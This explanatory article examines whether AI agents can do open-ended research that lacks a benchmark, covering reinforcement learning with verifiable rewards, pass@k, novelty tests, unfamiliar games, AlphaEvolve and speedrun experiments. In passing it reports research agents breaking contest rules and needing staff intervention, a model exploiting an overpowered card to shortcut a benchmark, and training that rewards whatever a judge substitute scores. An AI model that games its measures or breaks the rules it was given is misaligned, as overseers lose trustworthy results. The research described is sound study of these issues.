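# AI systems and novel research that has no established benchmark

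## How research differs from routine development

Automated research is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to discover things nobody yet knows, with little or no human help. Much of the interest in it concerns research on AI itself. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), their account of an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that the leading AI companies already use their best models to help build better ones. If AI systems did all of that work, each generation could design the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

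AI progress has been easiest to see where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests. Much research has no such check. There may be no agreed way to do the work, score it or catch mistakes, and people who study AI disagree about how much this limits what AI systems can do.

### The basic terms

A language model takes in text and produces text, including computer code. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, sometimes for days, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing its next step. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that makes this loop possible by supplying tools, a memory and standing instructions. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, so any test of an agent measures the model and scaffold together.

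A *verifier* is any procedure that decides whether an output is right or how good it is. It may be a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs line by line, a measurement such as running time, or a human or machine judge. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a verifier, used to compare systems. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, a model receives a real open-source code base and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. This description comes from *When AI builds itself* (2026), a review of AI's part in AI development by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

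A *scored task* is one whose goal and verifier both exist before the work starts. It allows *hill-climbing*, which means repeatedly making a change, measuring the result and keeping the change if the score went up. In one such test, which Anthropic runs on every model it releases, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude can keep rewriting and timing the code without anyone having to decide along the way what counts as an improvement. In *open-ended research*, the researcher has to decide that, as well as what to test, what would count as an answer and when to give up an approach.

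### The argument and its opponents

The argument that missing measures hold automated research back runs as follows:

1. Research lacks agreed methods, benchmarks and tests for errors.
2. AI systems that do research are therefore far outside their training distribution, the range of tasks and data from which a model learned, with the frequency of each kind.
3. They therefore do research badly.
4. Bad work costs more time than their speed saves, which slows automated research and development.

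The claim that tasks without benchmarks are unfamiliar to current models is based on how developers train those models. One important method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to results that an automatic verifier approves. Models get less of this practice on work without a verifier. Evidence is still needed both that a particular task is unfamiliar and that a model will be of little use on it. A model may have learned from thousands of papers about a kind of problem that has no benchmark. It may also handle unfamiliar tasks better than expected, or use so few resources on each failed attempt that making many attempts is still worthwhile.

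Few people have defended the whole argument in print. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) supports most of it, finding that current agents lack the judgement for such work and doubting that hill-climbing on verifiable tasks will bring explosive progress. Its evidence comes from shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. Kapoor and Narayanan don't base their argument on the training distribution, though, and they leave open that better-targeted training could remove the weakness. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) supports the link to training data more directly. It describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish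 and lists "bias toward training data defaults" among six recurring failures. Charles Foster of METR, which measures what AI agents can do, made a narrower point in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. He said there is a big gap between easily checkable, self-contained benchmark tasks and what AI research and development would require.

Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), grants that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but argues that it may not need to, because most AI research is "meat and potatoes" engineering. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, concedes that models often fail altogether to produce interesting hypotheses, but replies that a brilliant human with an army of automated junior researchers could supply them. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste (skill at choosing worthwhile problems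 and experiments), having people set directions while Claude does the rest would still produce compounding acceleration.

Clark co-founded Anthropic, and both his essay and the company's use Edison's line about inspiration and perspiration, so they count for rather less than two independent opinions. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. More importantly, Clark, Ball and Anthropic largely leave unchallenged the claim that AI systems lack judgement, but they dispute how much of research requires it. The answer depends on what one counts as research.

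### What counts as research

The standard definition for statistical purposes comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member governments need to count research spending in the same way. In the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an activity is research and development only if it meets five criteria together:

- *Novel*: it aims at new findings. For a business, that means findings new to the firm and not already in use in its industry, so copying and reverse engineering don't qualify.
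- *Creative*: it rests on original, not obvious, concepts and hypotheses.
- *Uncertain*: nobody can fix the kind of outcome, the cost or the time precisely at the outset, and the project may fail to reach its aim at all.
- *Systematic*: people plan it, budget for it and keep records of both process and outcome.
- *Transferable or reproducible*: others can use the new knowledge and repeat the results, including negative ones.

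The "development" in this definition is experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes and generates further knowledge. The definition excludes routine development. For instance, a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug is research, but the ordinary blood test at a medical check-up is not. Software work qualifies only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. This excludes building a website with existing tools, adding user functions to an existing program and routine debugging of existing systems, though debugging counts while experimental development is still going on.

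The OECD does not count plain hill-climbing as research, such as when a factory tunes its automatic welding equipment for maximum speed and efficiency. It does count more efficient algorithms based on new techniques. Whether work is research depends on whether it produces new knowledge, so a higher score alone doesn't settle the question. The OECD also wrote in 2015 that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D", and required the contribution of a researcher. Read literally, this would exclude fully automated research by definition, but it is a convention for filling in surveys, not evidence about what machines can do.

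None of the five criteria concerns how a result is verified, so a project can meet all of them and still end in a result that a computer can check in a second. An older distinction is more useful for the part of the argument about missing measures.

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, asked whether there are problems AI cannot solve because they lack definite structure. He called a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of six features. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical process for applying it. The second is a "problem space" that can represent the starting point, the goal and every state the solver might consider in between. Third, the problem space should be able to represent the possible moves between states. Fourth, it should be able to represent any knowledge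 the solver can acquire. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation must predict the effects of actions with complete accuracy. Sixth, all this must take only practicable amounts of computation and search. An ill-structured problem lacks structure in some of these respects.

Simon had reservations about treating even the search for a proof in formal logic as a well-defined problem, although a mechanical proof checker can test the result. A solver may need an analogy with another proof, or a way of representing the problem that nobody specified in advance, and then the space of possible moves was never fully defined. Chess fits the description less well, because although a best move exists in principle, a program in practice maximises an approximate evaluation function, and the move that scores highest can be far from the one that wins the game.

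Designing a house is a largely ill-structured problem. The architect starts with no definite criterion for a good design and no complete list of materials or forms. Drawings and models help, but they don't predict every fault, such as a leaking roof. Architects manage by breaking the job into parts. The house is divided into a floor plan and a structure, the structure eventually leads to a heating system, and the heating system has a required indoor temperature and an expected outdoor minimum. The architect is working on a fairly definite problem at any given moment, but Simon describes the whole as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large".

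Simon was an early opponent of this argument. He concluded that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, and that AI would need no new kind of process to handle the latter. He offered a schematic design, a problem solver coupled to a memory, rather than a machine that designed houses. He also saw that solving the parts one at a time neglects the connections between them, and that a later step can undo an earlier one unnoticed. His optimism faces a further difficulty because the architect's structure comes from long-term memory and reference books. Where the relevant experience is missing, there is little to retrieve, and a modern model's training distribution starts to matter.

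### A bug fix and a research question

Anthropic gives fixing a broken export button as a typical request to a junior employee. The engineer knows the goal beforehand, because the button should export a file. The engineer also knows the method, at least in outline, which is to reproduce the fault, trace it to some piece of code, change the code and run it again. The project's test suite, plus a new test for the button, shows whether the fix works. The likely errors are also familiar. The fix may cover only one case or break something else, and programmers write tests to catch these failures.

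Anthropic gave a team of agents a question from AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? This matters because people may one day have to oversee systems more capable than themselves. The question sets a general goal but doesn't define "reliably" or specify which kinds of task it covers. There is no standard method, and finding one is most of the work. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which used the weak supervisor's own performance as the floor and that of the strong model trained on correct answers as the ceiling. This turned an open question into a scored task before the agents began. A method may still do well on the chosen measure and fail elsewhere, and no test suite exists to reveal such failures. In this case, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

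### Novelty and checkability

The research question is newer than the bug fix, and its answer is harder to check. A task can be new without being hard to check, or hard to check without being new, as the following table shows, but people who make the four-link argument tend to treat the two as one property.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Fixing a bug in a program that has a test suite | Writing ordinary code that other engineers can easily understand and build on |
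| **New** | Proving an open theorem in a form that a mechanical proof checker can read | Finding out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one |

Readable code is an everyday product, but there is no agreed test for it. Anthropic reports that its own staff don't fully agree on how the quality of Claude's code compares with that of human code. Nobody has proved an open theorem, but a proof checker can settle whether a formal proof of it is valid. If the lack of a verifier holds AI systems back, they should do comparatively well on open theorems and have trouble with readable code. If novelty is the obstacle, the opposite should be true.

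"New" is also ambiguous. The OECD compares a finding with what an industry already knows, whereas the training-distribution claim concerns what a particular model has learned. Techniques that are common in the training data can produce a result that is new to the world, while a company's twenty-year-old in-house procedure may be absent from that data.

Both properties come in degrees. Anthropic describes a career that runs from the export button, through "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load", to choosing what a team should build next quarter, and each step leaves the employee more to decide. Verifiers also vary in reliability. Clark notes that about 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known image benchmark, are wrong or ambiguous, so a score near the top partly measures the benchmark's mistakes. Similarly, the OECD draws no sharp line in aerospace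 and defence, where it relies on "engineering judgement" to determine when novelty ends and routine development begins.

Most AI research projects mix research with routine development. Toner and colleagues divide the work roughly by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. The two jobs overlap, and Toner and colleagues caution that little data exists on what AI research and development consists of. Ball goes further and reports that laboratory executives have for years called the distinction between research and engineering false. To show what might follow, he imagines a laboratory in which 800 of 1,000 technical staff pursue gains within the current approach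 and 200 look for new approaches. He says the figures are invented, but much of the optimistic case depends on the real proportion being similar.

Researchers have given mixed answers. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), six participants predicted that systems able to pass a set of proposed tests, including tests of implementing and debugging experiments, could significantly automate the field. Some descriptions of daily work suggested that such systems might take over half of researchers' current hours. Two participants were more sceptical, arguing that research relies on more open-ended and difficult tasks. One participant also cautioned that the share of hours AI takes over may be a poor guide to its effect on progress, which could be much larger or smaller.

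## What it means for a task to lie outside a model's training

Language models learn in stages, and a task missing from one stage may be common in another. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns facts, programming languages and much of what people have written about solving problems. Pretraining needs no verifier because the text supplies the right answer. Developers call the resulting model a base model.

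Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, comes later. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out its usual form. The model receives a task x and writes an output y. A verifier returns V(x, y), which is 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not. Training aims to make the expected reward as large as possible:

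J(θ) = Σ D(x) · π(y | x, θ) · V(x, y)

The sum runs over all tasks and all possible outputs. D(x) is how often task x comes up in training, θ stands for the model's parameters, and π(y | x, θ) is the probability that a model with those parameters responds to x with y. J is therefore the average reward for the model's own attempts at the training tasks. People choose D and V beforehand, so training can raise J only by changing θ.

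Nobody can list all possible outputs, so the model makes a handful of attempts at each task. Training makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task. Slightly simplified, each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average reward. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a credit of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

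The same effect is more complete when a task has no verifier. V(x, y) then has no value, so the task cannot appear in the sum, and no attempt at it changes the model, however good. Much open-ended research has no verifier. Developers can use a rubric or a judge model instead, but then the model learns whatever that substitute rewards.

A task that isn't covered in RLVR may still be familiar from pretraining, and practice at debugging should help somewhat when a model runs experiments. How well a model handles an untrained task depends largely on how far its skills transfer from the tasks it was trained on.

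### Three kinds of novelty

Distribution shift is a difference between the tasks a model trained on and those it meets in use. It can be slight, as when a familiar kind of task becomes more common, or it can involve tasks unlike anything in training, which researchers call out of distribution. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, adapted the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity to separate three kinds of novelty in mathematics:

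- *Exploratory* novelty is a harder instance of a known kind. The training problems ask how many rectangles the sides and diagonals of an octagon can form, and the test problems ask the same about a dodecagon.
- *Compositional* novelty requires a new combination of known skills. The model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
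- *Transformative* novelty requires a new kind of approach. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, and it can simply work through the cases. The test asks for words of length n from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. Working through cases gets out of hand, but there are 3ⁿ strings altogether and only three of them, those that repeat one letter n times, are impossible. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

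Sun and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. Training on easy problems helped with harder ones up to a point. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 percentage points on problems as difficult as those used in training and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even after the model trained on every easier level.

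Combining two practised skills usually brought little or no gain, although the two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points. On transformative problems, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. In one case, the model's accuracy on a set of unconventional matrix problems fell from 70% to 40% after it practised on conventional ones.

Results were more encouraging for code. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate practice on complications such as gravity and moving boxes. After training, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications it had practiced only separately, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills combine more easily in code because a program can merge two modules, while a mathematical problem may need a new step of reasoning. The model's success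 rate again stayed near zero on transformative problems, such as those involving special starting positions that make the ball repeat its path perfectly.

A model may easily complete a project that combines known components in a new way but fail at one that needs a new kind of approach. This difference is relevant to Jack Clark's claim that most AI research is "meat and potatoes" engineering, since much of that research consists of code.

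Both experiments show what one course of training taught a small model, so they are weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026. GPT-5, the strongest model in the coding tests, solved about 80% of the basic problems with several moving objects but only about 10% of those at medium difficulty. Work from 2026 adds support mainly for exploratory generalisation. In a synthetic test in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model trained only on chains of up to four reasoning steps also handled much longer ones. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) cites a more dramatic case, OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, as a sign that models can reason to some extent outside their training distribution. But a new combination of known techniques can also solve an open problem, so a solution alone doesn't establish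 transformative novelty.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If RLVR only makes a model do reliably what its base model could already do occasionally, more RLVR will not teach it research skills that the base model lacks. Researchers test whether RLVR is limited in this way using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the verifier.

The choice of k in pass@k can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%, since 256 attempts will almost always include a success. Now suppose that training raises the success rate to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 rises to 54%, while pass@256 falls to 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve 40 of the problems,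 however many attempts it gets.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt (k = 1), but their base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model outperformed its trained counterpart by about 9% at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

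Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in one set, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They also report that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions itself, but they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend what the smaller model could solve. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration, or training through many rounds of interaction with an environment, might do more.

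In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues soon took the opposing view that RLVR can go beyond the base model if it continues for long enough. Sun and colleagues note that the gains came on puzzles where the base model had done poorly. They also point out that large, mixed training sets make it hard to tell how a new skill arose. So they built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 video game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text format for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions.

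On one family of these puzzles, the base model failed all 128 attempts at every problem, so ordinary training had no success to reinforce and didn't improve the model. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a factory passed. Training with partial credit alone also stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of factories passing every test. But when they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards after a period of partial credit, the model had almost no success for about 450 more training steps, then suddenly found the approach and reached 100%.

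This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a procedure that the base model could not carry out in any realistic number of attempts. But the training method needed a verifier that could give partial credit for half-right answers, and it failed on a harder family of puzzles. Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if they resembled the target closely enough, and one set helped while another of similar difficulty didn't. A researcher with an open question may have neither a way to award partial credit nor a set of easier questions known to lead towards the answer.

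The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) partly reconciles the opposing views. It tracks individual problems during training and finds that the model learns to solve some that the base model failed in all 256 attempts, but stops solving others, so a falling average can hide real gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses among problems that the base model rarely solves, and proposes keeping the trained model's behaviour on those problems closer to the base model's.

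Other work measures how much RLVR changes a model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a base model with its trained version and finds that their preferred next tokens differ at only about 4% of positions. A hybrid that used the trained model's choice at those positions, and the base model's everywhere else, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training alters what the model outputs rather than how it internally represents errors in arithmetic. These findings support the view that RLVR mostly redirects existing abilities. However, a few different choices can determine whether a model solves a problem, so its abilities may change more than the small difference in text suggests.

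Whichever side is right about the pass@k comparison, a base model that produces one correct answer in 256 attempts is useful for research without a verifier only if someone can pick that answer out. Where checking takes a lot of work, the reliability that RLVR adds may matter more than the base model's wider coverage. Losing that coverage could still harm a project if the rare attempts include the unusual idea it needs.

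### Unfamiliar games

Researchers can also study novelty by giving a finished frontier model an environment it is unlikely to have seen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The best AI model scored 0.50% around the benchmark's release in March 2026, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper.

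ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September Astra had reached 62.7% in the Standard harness, a simple scaffold that is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% in a second scaffold, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The 37-point difference came from the scaffold and the settings, so a low score on an unfamiliar task doesn't by itself show a limit of the model's training.

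Astra also learned the games quickly. With the more generous scaffold and its maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It invented a compact notation to record objects, rules and plans. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong claim that models are helpless on unfamiliar tasks, although it is unclear from the scores how much earlier training on similar games helped Astra. ARC Prize cautions that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, and that they are less open-ended than the real world.

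Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested learning over a longer period in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Models repeatedly played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game in which one session takes a person two to four hours. They had the rulebook and could keep notes. Only the last fifth of the sessions counted, so the models could experiment in the earlier ones.

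In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 sessions of a game. All three scored far below an expert who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. They tried few of the available card decks and took on too much "fatigue", a penalty that shortens the game. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 incurred 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", but acknowledged that the models might play better with a different set-up.

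That result did not last long. Since Astra's release, frontier models have on average scored above the human median and occasionally matched the best human, according to the current page for Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten sessions than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. These gains are signs of learning from practice, but Epoch AI has changed its methods several times, partly because an outside audit found that the set-up probably held models back.

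Astra's first results also show how a score can mislead. It got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI considered the strategy legitimate but banned the card because it let players bypass much of the planning the benchmark was supposed to measure.

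Both games are easier than research in a crucial way, because players can tell when they have succeeded. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't state the goal, but a player who reaches it completes the level. Players of Earthborne Rangers must discover their objectives, but the game records the missions they complete. A researcher may finish an experiment and still not know whether the result is right or whether the question was worth asking. Success in these games is evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules when it gets feedback, but it doesn't show how the model would do without feedback. It is also hard to draw conclusions about research from failure in these games, since a model has probably read far more about machine learning than about an obscure board game.

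### Can anyone measure the distance?

The second step in the argument about automated research is the claim that AI systems doing it are far outside their training distribution. Controlled experiments can test claims of this kind because the experimenters decide what goes into the training set. OMEGA sets a maximum difficulty for training and tests above it, and the Manufactoria puzzles use a format that didn't exist before. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) extends the approach to models whose training data outsiders can't control. It tests them on esoteric programming languages, which are strange by design and rarely used, and compares the results with those in mainstream languages, which represent familiar work.

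This is much harder to do for a whole research project. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* defines reasoning as in distribution if both its path and its answer are close to an example in the training data, but concedes that such ideas are poorly defined for most problems in ordinary language. One reason is that people can break the same problem down at different levels of detail. For example, a project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one can be described broadly as the familiar steps of choosing a method, running it and comparing the results, but a detailed description would include a method that nobody has found yet.

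Perplexity, the measure Yue and colleagues used to compare solutions, is of limited use here because it requires a finished text, which a project doesn't have at the start. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a text, so a low value means that the model predicts the text well. A model might also predict a clear explanation of a discovery well, line by line, without being able to make the discovery.

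People usually infer how far a task lies from a model's training from the model's failures. Epoch AI did so openly, noting that the boundaries of training data have become harder to know as companies spend billions of dollars on it, and reasoning that focused training could plausibly have improved play in the board game. Trehan and Chopra also relied on behaviour when they inferred a "bias toward training data defaults" in their research agents. Such inferences can be reasonable, but they become circular if the model's failure is the only evidence that a task was unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity is then used to explain the failure. They can also go out of date quickly, as the board game shows.

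In a fairer test, independent experts would rate the novelty of each step before an agent began, and researchers would then check whether failures were concentrated in the steps rated most novel. They would need to compare those steps with equally difficult familiar ones and try more than one scaffold. Rating steps rather than whole projects makes sense because a project can be open-ended as a whole but consist mostly of well-defined parts, as Simon observed of an architect designing a house. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, for example, the agents' first hypotheses resembled the experts', which would be surprising if the whole project were unfamiliar to the models.

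## Research tasks that come with a score

If the lack of a verifier is what holds AI systems back, they should do well at research once people supply one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* surveys recent tests of automated AI research and finds that most include a verifier. Agents' scores have risen quickly, but how much the scores matter depends on what people decided beforehand and on whether the agents' methods work outside the test.

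### Generate, test and keep

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms by writing many programs and keeping the best ones. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer first provides three things: instructions for the task, an initial program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

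1. It takes some of the better programs from a database, which at first holds only the initial program.
2. It gives them, with a prompt, to language models, which write changes to the code.
3. It runs each new program in isolation, and the evaluator scores the result.
4. It ranks the new programs and adds the best correct ones to the database, so that later rounds can build on them.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the search to natural selection, with the language models supplying mutations and the evaluator acting as the fitness function. The search progresses by filling the database with better programs, and the language models don't need to learn anything.

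If AlphaEvolve kept only the top-scoring programs, its database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve uses two techniques from evolutionary computing. One splits the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. The other, called MAP-Elites, keeps the best program in each of many categories, such as short and long programs. A short program with an unusual idea can then survive even if a longer one scores higher.

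Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that their system, AlphaEvolve, improved the scheduling of work in Google's data centres and sped up the training of the language model it runs on. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the previous record of 49 came from an algorithm Volker Strassen published 56 years earlier.

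Writing a good evaluator can be a research project in itself. Experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards until the search produced valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026).

### How repeated attempts add up

A system that usually fails can still be useful if it can try often enough. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

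1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Hill-climbing can do much better than independent attempts because it saves partial successes. Suppose a solution needs three separate changes, and a model has a 2% chance of finding each one in a given attempt. Finding all three at once would take 125,000 attempts on average. If each change raises the score by itself, the system can find them one after another in about 150 attempts.

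The formula is useful only if the verifier is reliable. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. In 100 attempts with p = 0.02, it will pass about two correct answers and one wrong one, few enough for someone to check by hand. But if only one attempt in 10,000 is correct, the verifier will pass about 100 wrong answers for every correct one. More attempts don't improve that ratio, because wrong answers increase in proportion to correct ones.

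The attempts also must not all fail for the same reason. Suppose a model can never solve half the problems in a set and solves the other half on 4% of attempts. Its average success rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each problem will solve only about 49% of the set, and even a million attempts won't solve more than half.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) ran into this problem in *ResearchGym*. They took five papers that had won recognition at 2025 machine-learning conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code. They kept the data, the scoring scripts and the baselines, which are the older methods that the new one was meant to beat. An agent had to invent its own method that beat the best baseline. It could search the web, but the researchers blocked pages about the original papers.

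An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. Only one of the 15 runs beat the baseline. That run, on explaining the predictions of time-series models, also beat the published method on one measure, by 0.589 to 0.463. On the task's other measure, the agent's best score was 0.525, below even the baseline's 0.573. The claim that the agent outperformed a published method depends on averaging the two measures.

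A success rate of one in 15 would give about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But the agents had no success in 12 runs on the other four tasks, and the similarity of their ideas is a reason to doubt that more runs would have helped. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. The methods had different names, but they all combined a small set of added parameters with a penalty for changing whatever mattered to earlier tasks.

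The agents also had trouble carrying out good ideas. Even when the researchers told them the main idea of the missing method, the agents' results fell short of the baselines. Some agents kept watching training jobs that had already crashed. When given extra time and money, the agents spent most of it on retries. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each in its developer's own scaffold, were similarly unreliable. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones run experiments much better.

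### Faster training

Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up training code. It reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

People had fixed the starting code, the goal and the correctness checks. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against expecting a similar gain in real training. The rise from 3 to 52 across models is better evidence, because each model faced the same task. The human figure covers one working day at most, and a person might go well past 4 with more time.

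The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, so agents' results can be compared with the best human results. Contestants train a small language model with 124 million parameters. In one version, they may change only the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters during training) and related settings, not the model's architecture or data. The aim is to reach a fixed level of prediction error in as few training steps as possible.

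*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports that agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a version of the speedrun for two weeks and made about 10,000 training runs. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

The agents had considerable help. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when agents broke the rules or focused too much on one method. The agents could also read other contestants' public submissions, and Opus took an optimiser from them for its winning entry. In a separate phase, where every idea had to pass a novelty check, the agents failed to improve on the baseline.

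Prime Intellect removed internet access for its follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covered 153 runs by 18 models. Agents started from a training recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the latest human claim was 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human claim. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starting points and beat a slightly stricter target on average. The chance of passing this test by luck alone was about one in a thousand.

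Most of the models found the same good ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run or a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger ones reran experiments with borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. Fable 5 even tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but improved them together.

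No model produced a fundamentally new method. The components that worked all resembled published ones, which the models had probably learned about in pretraining. This fits the evidence that models combine familiar components more easily than they invent new approaches, but it also shows that they can gain a lot without inventing anything.

It is unclear how useful the results are outside the contest. Prime Intellect doubts that the methods would necessarily scale up or be used in real training. METR (2026) reviewed the speedrun's official records and found four from late 2025 and early 2026 that credited both an AI agent and a person. It judged the agents' contributions so far to be "relatively shallow".

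### From small models to production

The agents that studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one had more freedom than those in the speedrun. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with half a billion parameters as the supervisor and one with four billion as the student. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

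(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

A result of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means training on the supervisor's flawed answers worked as well as training on correct ones.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison favours the agents, because they were free to invent new methods. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

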